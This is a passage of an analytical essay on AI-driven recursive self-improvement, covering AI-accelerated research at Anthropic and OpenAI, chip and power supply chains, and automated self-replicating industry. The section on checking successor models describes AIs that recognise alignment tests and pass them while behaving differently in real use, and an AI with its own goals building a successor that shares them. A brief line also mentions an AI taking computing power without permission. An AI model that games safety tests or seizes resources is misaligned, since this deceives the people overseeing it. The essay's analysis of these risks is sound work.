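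The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On these figures, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

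Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at that share. METR got access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff, and in exchange Anthropic could remove anything from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its judgement deserves some weight even without the data.

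The visible scores have other possible explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew the graph and found that the data also fitted a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering, although one of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

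Individual researchers at Anthropic report productivity gains much larger than the company's overall speedup, because writing code is only part of research. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, though METR treats this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had at least doubled a researcher's output, although some colleagues at METR disagreed.

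The 12-fold estimate was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. Even if these generous self-reports are accepted, the doubling would meet the standard for self-sustaining acceleration, 15 per cent per point, only if the newer model scored less than about five points higher on Anthropic's index. The index has recently been rising about 29 points a year, so five points takes about two months.

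METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. The finding weakens the objection about experiments but doesn't settle it. Anthropic's stock of chips has also kept growing, so we can't tell from its recent progress what would happen if the hardware stayed fixed.

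### Faster progress at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence concerns *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers test the model on text kept out of the training data and usually measure its errors as *loss*, or *log-perplexity*, where lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76.

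In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but would take one year at the new rate.

The sevenfold figure is larger than Anthropic's twofold one but is weaker evidence of self-improvement. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) plausibly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research to computers that had become much larger. If so, the slope is steep partly because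 progress had been so slow in the years before.

The loss figures fit this explanation. TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. It also cautions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and that the sample of held-out text is small.

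Loss also doesn't measure improvements that come after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's models therefore improved a great deal during the years when the loss graph was nearly flat.

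OpenAI's models went from little success on open mathematical problems to many results within months. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similar surge as early as 2027, because people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. But he acknowledges that this research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, and a proof checker can't establish whether a new training method will work.

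The critic Ramez Naam expects slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasts of rapid self-improvement rely on benchmarks that a program can score, while real research is messier. OpenAI's internal data show agents finishing much shorter tasks than the forecasts predict. Counting only tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. This fits METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The pattern could still change, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

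### Physical limits

Comparing human learning with AI training gives some evidence of how much more efficient the training could become. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, their brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 times as many. If software could learn as efficiently as a brain, developers could therefore reach human-level ability with about one five-hundredth of that compute, which amounts to doubling efficiency nine times. The comparison is rough, because evolution prepared the brain for much of what it learns, while a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read. The brain is also unlikely to be the most efficient learner physically possible.

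Prediction loss also can't fall to zero, because the next token is always partly random, and OpenAI doesn't know how low it can go. Progress on the graph would slow near that minimum, although OpenAI expects small reductions there to bring larger gains in intelligence.

Hardware has far more room to improve. Under Landauer's principle, an ideal computer could perform roughly a hundred million times as many operations as an Nvidia H100 chip for the same energy. Heat, manufacturing and the energy needed to move data will keep real chips well below that limit. The physical limits on software and hardware seem too distant to prevent a digital mind from becoming much more capable, but engineers may run out of workable ideas long before they reach them.

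### Checking the successor

A developer has to establish that a new model is more capable than the last and that it still behaves as intended, which is called alignment. Benchmarks can measure capability fairly well. Developers mostly test alignment by putting the model in situations where it could misbehave and seeing what it does. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a safety test can pass it and still behave differently in real use.

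OpenAI expects this problem to get worse as loss falls. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a limit for loss and other measures, and not go past it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Developers currently rely partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A proof checker such as Lean can't replace these methods, because it needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has written an exact statement of what it means for an AI to work as intended.

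If an AI had its own goals and wanted a more capable successor to share them, it would need some way to confirm that the successor did. Without careful checks, it might produce a successor that worked against it, so a cautious AI might improve itself more slowly than it could. Asking copies of the AI to check the design would help only with mistakes that the copies don't all make.

Faster progress would also leave less time for checking. At *r* = 1.5, if the first doubling took six months, the tenth would take about three weeks. A month-long safety review would then take longer than the improvement itself. The developer would have to either slow development to the pace of the reviews or hand the reviews over to AI systems.

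## How could an AI get more computing power?

Better software gets more work out of each chip, but running many more copies of an AI or many more experiments will eventually require more chips. The fastest way to get them is for the AI's owners to buy them, and the slowest is to build new factories and power stations first.

### Investment by its owners

An AI could get more computing power just by doing its job, because a company that earns money from it has a reason to give it more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than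 $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, cost $35.8 billion and holds 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 for each. At that price, this $957 billion would buy about 30 million, nearly twice as many as were running at the end of 2025. The true number is lower because the companies spend some of the money on things other than AI.

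Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion, the largest future project on its list, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, computing power would double about every ten months, so growth will slow a little unless someone announces a larger project.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together are already spending more than they take in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says they had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short a year later. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion the same way.

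Investors can cover such gaps for a while. But if spending kept growing by 60 per cent a year after 2027, it would reach almost $10 trillion in 2031, about a twelfth of what the world economy now produces. AI would probably have to be doing a large share of the world's work by then to justify that expense. Epoch AI similarly thinks that speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

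### When one copy pays for another

An AI could also earn money and use it to rent chips. An AI can't normally sign a contract, so a person or company would have to sign for it. Large AI companies already rent computing capacity from one another. For example, Cleanview reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity at SpaceX's Colossus sites.

Whether a copy can pay for more copies depends on a simple division:

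copies it can support = income per hour ÷ (chips per copy × rent per chip per hour)

In early December 2026, renting an Nvidia B200 chip cost $8.92 an hour by one index, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). An AI copy that ran on one such chip and earned $30 an hour could pay its own rent and that of two more copies, with a little left over. The table covers other cases. A value below 1 means the copy can't pay its own rent.

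| Income per hour | One chip per copy | Four chips per copy | Eight chips per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $30 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| $100 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Current models are cheaper than the table suggests, because many copies share a chip. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 amounted to 7 million digital workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average rent of about $2.80 an hour for an H100 in early 2026, or $67 a day. If each of the 15 workers does eight hours of work a day, each costs less than 60 cents per hour worked. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, 400,000 workers, each costs about $10 an hour. Both figures are well below most professional wages in rich countries, but they apply only to work that GPT-5 could do.

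But a copy's income would probably not stay at the human wage. If owners kept adding copies until each earned only its hardware costs, as Hanson expects, they would drive down the price of the work and drive up the rent of the chips. Something like this happened in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of AI output fell over the year while the rent of AI chips rose. The rent of a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months. If a copy used a whole B200 and earned $9 an hour, its surplus would have fallen from $2.62 to $0.08 an hour.

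Buying chips can be cheaper than renting them for anyone who has the capital. 中财网 reports that the rent on a chip covers its purchase price in about nine months. If rents held steady and electricity cost little, an owner who saved the rent from each chip until it could buy another would double the stock about every nine months.

Rental prices may change, however, and chips are not always available. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so an ordinary buyer could not have rented one at short notice. 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that by December some AI companies were reselling rented capacity they didn't need, and that prices for multi-year contracts had dropped sharply. It also reports that customers had not bought enough extra AI output to make up for the lower prices. An AI that planned to grow by selling its labour would need customers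 to keep finding new uses for it.

An AI might also take computing power without permission, but it could then use only existing chips, which their owners could switch off.

### Getting more from the same chips

Besides using better algorithms, an AI could get more computing done by using existing hardware more fully. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum electrical power, because of idle time and maintenance. If computing output rose in proportion to power use, running them at full capacity would increase output by at most two-thirds. One simple way to reduce idle time is to use a cluster to serve customers between training runs.

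An AI could also compute faster on the same chip by using less precise numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and twice as many on 4-bit numbers, though the lower precision may reduce accuracy.

An operator can also match chips to different parts of the job. Reading a request takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched from memory, while the speed of writing an answer depends more on how fast the memory delivers data. Huawei therefore makes one version of the Ascend 950 for reading, with cheap memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, and another for writing, with memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI thinks the design is a response to a shortage of fast memory.

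These savings take days or months instead of years, but each can be made only once. A chip that already does 4-bit arithmetic all day can do little more useful work without new algorithms.

### From a design to a working chip

Making more chips means expanding a chain of industries, most of which depend on a few firms. A designer such as Nvidia lays out the circuits. A lithography machine then uses light to project the pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. A chip factory, or *fab*, repeats the printing, etching and coating many times, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies.

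A die can be at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two dies to eight stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), each made of memory dies piled on top of one another. Thousands of tiny wires in a thin layer of silicon underneath connect the parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, also does most of this packaging.

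| Step | Dominant firms | Time or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | About two years between Nvidia's generations |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | China unlikely to have its own before 2030 |
| Processor dies | TSMC | About three months from wafer to packaged chip; years for a new fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sold out; shortage likely through 2027 |
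| Packaging | TSMC | About 10% short at the end of 2026 |
| Data centre | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX | Eight months to two years |
| Electricity | Local utilities; on-site gas turbines | Often years for a grid connection; less for turbines |

The three months are a JP Morgan estimate for TSMC, quoted by SoylentNews. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC needs about eight.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. That is more than all manufacturers together had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, so the number of chips is growing by less than a third. Most of the growth in computing power comes from better chips, each worth almost four H100s on average.

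The main limit on AI chip production has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the limit. The four leading American chip designers bought nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and by the end of the year it made up about two-thirds of their spending on components. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

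Processor dies have been easier to get, because the same fabs also serve phones and PCs. The four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. Taking all of it would multiply their supply by nine, or just over three doublings, after which they would have to wait for new fabs.

Shortages of less prominent parts can also delay the supply chain. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026) cites an estimate that supply of the best glass cloth, which goes into the boards beneath the chips, would fall more than 40 per cent short of demand in the second half of 2026. Only one company, Nittobo, makes the top grade.

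### Electricity

Chips need a building with enough electricity to run them. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks can draw up to 20.4 gigawatts (GW), almost twice New York City's peak demand. S&P Global estimates that the servers expected to ship by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 GW of additional capacity, about three times what those 99 data centres can draw.

In the United States, electricity for data centres is already hard to obtain. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 GW short by 2028. Borecraft cites the research firm Omdia's claim that 30 to 50 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 will be delayed until 2028. Some of the chips now in production could therefore go unused in storage.

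Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. For Colossus 2, the company put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Cleanview counted 59 of them in satellite images from May 2026. Civil rights and environmental groups sued, alleging that the turbines had no permits. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. An AI with excellent engineering skills would still need permits for its turbines, or a court willing to let it run them without permits.

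New chips do more work with the same power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Even if the real gain is half that, a data centre that replaced its Blackwell chips with Rubin could more than double its compute without a new power station.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

China has the opposite problem. According to Heffernan, it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, but it can't make or buy enough advanced chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026, mainly from satellite images of the site's cooling equipment, that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

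| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2,100 watts | 850 watts |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger uses about 18 per cent as much power as Colossus 2 but has only 7 per cent of the compute, because Huawei's chips need two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. Horinger's substation can deliver 304 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so the site has power to spare. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million in early 2027.

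Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said the company couldn't meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

American export controls caused much of this shortage. China can't buy EUV machines, and Heffernan cites an estimate that only about 26 per cent of the dies SMIC makes with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Horinger therefore shows how hard it is to rebuild the chip industry without its leading suppliers, even for a country with plenty of money, engineers and electricity. An AI whose owners could buy from ASML and TSMC would have a much easier task.

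### Would chipmaking hold back rapid growth?

Damon Binder has calculated how fast an automated economy could grow. His critics expect advanced chipmaking to be the main obstacle, because the industry is extremely complex and new capacity takes years to build. They think it's unclear whether even a huge increase in spending could make up for that. One critic suggested that chipmaking might start to limit growth after the economy's fourth doubling instead of its first.

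Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the machinery and buildings an automated economy would need. He puts the cost of an eight-chip server at $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Using Carlsmith's central figure, the server could match 130 employees, at about $3,300 each. Binder's central figure for a robot body is $30,000.

He also argues that an industry can make up for long lead times by building more at once. Suppose demand for chips doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build. Capacity must then grow eightfold in three years, so at any moment builders would be working on up to seven times the existing capacity. If existing fabs were 1 per cent of the economy's capital, those under construction would add at most 7 per cent, which is expensive but affordable.

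Binder's calculation assumes that construction began three years ago. If demand jumped without warning, no amount of money could open a fab next month. His critics are partly answering a different question, because he considers an economy already arranged for growth and they are mostly thinking about how to get there from today's. He also admits that he hasn't studied chipmaking in detail, and that one of the larger industries in his data could hide a bottleneck. Those data describe the American economy, while ASML and most of TSMC's fabs are outside the United States.

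Packaging offers a small test of the two views. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* reports that TSMC was heading for 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. That would be about ninefold growth in three years, or a doubling roughly every 11 months. Packaging has still been in short supply since 2023, according to I-Connect007, because demand grew even faster. This supports Binder's view, because it shows that a difficult step can expand quickly when customers pay for it. But packaging is easier to expand than EUV lithography, where one firm depends on its own specialised suppliers.

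The response of ASML and the memory makers to the present shortage would be better evidence. The critics' case would be much weaker if their output doubled within a year or two of a large rise in orders, and stronger if prices and waiting times rose while output barely increased. It would also help to know whether AI can speed up building a fab and getting it working well, which nobody has yet demonstrated on a whole plant.

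An AI might get round the need for EUV by using older chip technology, since fabs without EUV are easier to build. Judging by Horinger, chips made this way cost two and a half times as much for the same computing power, which would slow growth but not stop it. However, a teardown found that Huawei's main chip of 2025, the type that fills most of Horinger, contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chipmaking without the leading suppliers is therefore still unproven at scale.

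Much also depends on how much compute an AI worker needs. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, Binder's server would replace only 1.3 employees, at about $330,000 per employee. Chips would then cost more than ten times as much as the robot body, and chipmaking would no longer be a small part of the economy. Today's language models need little compute, which supports Binder's lower estimate, but a system that could do everything a person can might need much more.

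## Could machines build more machines without people?

Factories make robots and the equipment for chip plants and power stations, but they currently need people to run them. If AI and robots could do all of that work, each year's output could include the equipment and robots needed to produce more the next year. The human workforce can't grow this way, so an industry without human workers could eventually do more physical work than humanity can. How soon depends on how long the industry takes to double in size and whether it still needs people for anything essential.

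### A network of factories

The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself by following instructions on a tape. It moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against the tape, and throws it back if it is the wrong one. It joins the right parts together, then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes this machine and notes as a weakness that its surroundings supply finished parts, which it does not have to make.

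A robot contains motors, bearings, wires and chips. Each comes from a different factory, and those factories bought their machines from other factories. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought therefore expect a whole set of factories to reproduce itself, though no single robot could.

### Closure and the last few per cent

The NASA team sketched such an industry for the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" factory would land there, dig up soil, refine it, cast and cut parts, and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. In one working year it would make 100 tons of its own components, enough for a second factory. If every copy then did the same, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. The team called its figures crude estimates, meant only to show that the idea was possible.

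*Closure* is the share of its own parts, materials and know-how that a self-reproducing industry can provide without outside help. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, full closure includes both the parts and the tools that make them. It also includes energy and information, so a lunar factory that made all its own parts but took instructions from engineers on Earth would still depend on people.

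Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies of manufacturing in space that found 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

Those last few per cent are the hardest partly because filling one gap opens others. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a machine for grinding them, and that machine has parts the factory may not be able to make either. Suppose each part on the list adds an average of *m* new parts. The complete list is then

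original parts × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = original parts ÷ (1 − *m*)

At *m* = 0.5 the list doubles, and at 0.9 it grows tenfold. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends, so full closure is impossible.

Rare materials cause a similar problem. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. Reaching 90 per cent closure would take 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, depending on the design. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for a factory built from 18 chemical elements, but almost 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. The team suggested importing the last 5 to 10 per cent, or designing machines around elements common at the site.

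On Earth the problem is smaller. The world's existing industries already make all of their own machines, so they have closure in parts and materials, but people supply the labour and much of the know-how. An automated industry could also buy whatever it couldn't make. Partial closure would be enough for a great deal of growth, up to a limit:

largest possible output = outside supply ÷ (1 − closure)

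If people could supply a million tonnes a year of vitamin parts (those an industry can't make for itself), an industry with 95 per cent closure could produce 20 million tonnes of machinery a year, and one with 99 per cent closure could produce 100 million. Beyond that, output could grow only as fast as the outside supply. Nobody knows how small an industry with full closure could be.

### How long would the machines take to double?

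Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's machines, run by plentiful AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies.

One estimate of how quickly factories could double their buildings and equipment uses figures for American manufacturers, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If everything they produced were more buildings and equipment, they would match what they already had in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1, years. If each new machine also started work as soon as it was finished, and none wore out, the stock would double in about 1.4 years.

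The published note contains two errors, neither of which changes the result. It gives the dollar figures in billions, but they must be in trillions, because $5.4 billion would pay for less than a sixth of the Colossus 2 data centre. It also inverts the formula, showing output divided by capital instead of capital divided by output.

Several adjustments bring the estimate to about a year. Building a complex factory often takes more than a year, which lengthens the doubling time a little. The calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making equipment. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to cost less than those wages, and think that running factories day and night would more than offset the cost of the robots. They also suggest that highly capable AI managers could make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Without that last adjustment, the estimate stays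 at around two years.

The other estimate asks how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot might do three times as much by working day and night, and twice as much again by matching the best workers, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. (The note prints this formula upside down as well.)

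Five months is too short because the price covers only the use of an existing factory. Suppose manufacturers normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years. For the number of robots to double every *T* years, the factory has to pay for itself in *T* years, so the factory cost included in each robot's price is multiplied by 10 ÷ *T*. If factories account for a fifth of today's price, a robot pays for itself in about 13 months. If they account for half, it takes about 19 months, and if they account for all of it, just over two years. Davidson and Hadshar get a similar range, one to two years, then cut it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price.

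They trust this method less than the other. One reason to agree is that it values a robot's work at a human wage, which would fall if robots became plentiful. At the end of the same note, they estimate that the first real doublings would take "a few years", and mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high. The latest doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years.

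### The von Neumann growth rate

Neither estimate follows the whole supply chain. A robot factory can't double its output unless the supply of steel, power and machine tools needed to make robots also doubles. Binder accounts for these inputs using *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, might show how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to produce the metal. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

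Von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. For each industry,

output = inputs used up by all industries + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment required

Suppose an economy has a single industry, which makes $100 million of machinery a year. It uses $40 million of this as inputs and $10 million to replace worn-out machines, which leaves $50 million for expansion. If it needs $100 million of equipment to produce $100 million of machinery a year, it can grow by 50 per cent a year. With about 400 industries, there are about 400 such equations. Solving them gives the mix of industries in which all can grow at the same rate, called the *von Neumann growth rate*.

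Binder replaced human workers in the tables with robots at $30,000 each and computing power at Carlsmith's central estimate. He then varied how intensively the factories would run. *Emergency utilisation* is a Census Bureau benchmark for what plants could produce in a national emergency, which is somewhat less than they would produce by running every hour of the week. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate.

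| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories used as they are now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and chips paid for, factories used as now | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Robots and chips paid for, emergency utilisation | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Production methods chosen for an economy without workers | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

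Today's economy grows by a few per cent a year because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them. In Binder's automated economy, the output is mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, which are used to expand production further.

His $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy would take about a year to double because the mines, power stations and everything else the robot depends on produce much less each year for every dollar they cost. Cheaper robots would therefore speed up growth only a little. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years.

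The shortest doubling times in the table assume that factories would change how they work. Because labour was expensive, American companies bought costly machines to save on wages. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needed much less equipment for each ton of steel. With cheap robot workers, the old method could be better. Binder found that, if labour is treated as free, the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947.

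He also removed things that exist only because people work there, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. That step is fairly safe, and by itself it raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 when delays are treated in more detail than in the table. Other steps are much less certain. One assumes cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, which makes sense when the economy will outgrow a machine long before it breaks. However, the limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be came from the AI model Claude, not from measurements. A doubling time of about a year is therefore much better supported than one of four months.

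### Construction delays

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. In a fast-growing economy this is costly, because the same materials could have been reproducing themselves elsewhere. Binder illustrates the effect with a simple model of an economy with one industry:

*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*g*τ)

Here *a* is the growth rate without delays, τ is the delay in years between making equipment and putting it to work, and *g* is the resulting growth rate. The equipment starting work today was made τ years ago, when the economy was *e*^(−*g*τ) times its present size, so there is less of it than is being made now. Since *g* appears on both sides of the equation, it can be found by trial and error. With *a* = 0.8 and a three-month delay, a guess of 0.68 gives 0.8 × *e*^(−0.17), which is about 0.68.

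| Delay | Growth rate if *a* = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate if *a* = 1.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 5 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 1.19 | 7 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 15 months |

A two-year delay cuts the slower economy's growth rate by half and the faster one's by two-thirds. Better equipment also helps less when construction is slow. Doubling *a* raises growth by three-quarters with a three-month delay, but by less than half with a two-year delay. An AI trying to expand quickly would eventually gain more from faster construction than from more productive machines.

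The delay is shorter than the full construction time because builders use the materials gradually. Binder counts a six-month project, about the fastest pace for a large factory today, as an average delay of about three months.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which is almost entirely heavy industry. The American economy has many restaurants and hospitals but makes few machine tools, and it can't turn restaurants and hospitals into machine tools. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and most of the rest is unsuitable.

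Binder modelled the change across 71 industries, holding people's consumption at its present level. Production of machinery and metals doubled within months because it started from a low base. Electricity grew slowest because power stations are expensive for what they produce and the economy already uses so much power. With realistic delays, he expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. The first doubling of electricity would be faster than growth during most of economic history, but it would still give a rival or a government some years to react.

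At first, the boom would make physical goods more expensive, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people for a while.

A small start would not delay growth for long. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13 per cent of national income into automated industry each year, and total output doubles after about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, it doubles after about twelve. The investment is 130 times smaller but the wait is less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the automated industry's own reinvestment.

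These timetables assume that investors are ready to act, and they start when AI can do all the work. Robots are not yet good enough for that. The forecasts described earlier, of production under human management, start from today's factories. Investors may begin building before full automation, which would shorten the wait.

### Ores, oil and power

Rapid growth would use up the best mines first. Copper is probably the most important case. The average ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. When ore is half as rich, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock, so the equipment needed for each tonne of copper roughly doubles. Binder estimates that the copper content of ore would fall to about 0.25 per cent in an economy five times the present size, and to 0.15 per cent at ten times. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms are thought to be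 locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy.

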